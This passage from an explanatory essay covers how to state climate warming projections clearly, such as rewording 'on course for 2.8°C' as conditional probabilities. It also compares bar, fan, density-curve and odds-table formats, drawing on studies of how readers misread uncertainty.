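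> If countries cut emissions as fast as the Very Low scenario assumes and remove about 655 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by 2150, the central estimate is that warming peaks at around 1.8°C and falls to 1.6°C in 2100, with a 5% chance of less than 1.1°C.

The current-policy figure usually appears in this form:

> The world is on course for 2.8°C.

"On course" turns a projection into a forecast, and 2.8°C is UNEP's 66% level, not its median. With UNEP's numbers, the sentence becomes:

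> If governments kept today's policies until 2100, warming would have a one-in-three chance of passing 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels and a one-in-ten chance of passing 3.4°C.

A writer who wants a single central figure can use Climate Action Tracker's median of 2.7°C under the same condition. Writers should use "expect" only when citing a study that also gives probabilities to emissions.

The new versions are two to five times as long as the old ones, and some readers will still drop the condition, as happened with RCP8.5. Putting the condition first at least makes it harder to quote the number without it.

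### Bars, fans, curves and odds

None of these experiments compared the four common ways of presenting a warming range side by side, so the choice rests partly on judgement.

A bar is the simplest way to show a range. Seven bars side by side show that the scenarios overlap, but readers can also mistake the span from the bottom of the lowest bar to the top of the highest for a forecast. A bar's hard edges probably encourage readers to treat them as limits, and an unmarked bar doesn't show which values are more probable. A dot at the median helps with that, judging by what Dieckmann and colleagues found about best estimates.

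A fan chart draws the median as a line through time, with shaded ranges that widen around it. It is the only one of the four that shows whether the temperature is still rising in 2100, especially if the axis continues to 2150. Each scenario needs its own fan, and the fans lie on top of one another until about mid-century. Combining the scenarios into one fan would require a probability for each.

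A density curve shows how probability is spread along the temperature scale, which readers of a bare range have to guess. Dieckmann and colleagues found that simple graphics made people's ideas of the distribution's shape more alike. But probability is the area under the curve, which is hard to judge by eye, and a 3% tail looks like almost nothing.

A table of odds lists the chances instead of showing them in a picture. The table below does this for the Medium scenario in 2100. The last row is Hausfather's count, and the others come from a log-normal curve.

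| Warming above 1850–1900 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 2.0°C | 2% |
| 2.0–2.5°C | 19% |
| 2.5–3.0°C | 37% |
| 3.0–3.5°C | 28% |
| 3.5–4.0°C | 11% |
| Above 4.0°C | 3% |

The experiments best support this format. Budescu and colleagues found that numbers reduced misreadings, and Juanchich and colleagues found that they kept attention on the event. The format also sets no upper or lower limit that actual warming could fall outside. For general readers, a bar with a marked median and a short table of odds is probably the best combination, with a fan chart for anyone planning past 2100.

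A clear graph does not make up for poor wording. Juanchich and colleagues showed 481 people a graph of how many models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then asked them to complete a statement containing "unlikely" or "small possibility". The 86% who answered all three questions about the graph correctly chose values beyond every model's projection just as often as those who had misread it.
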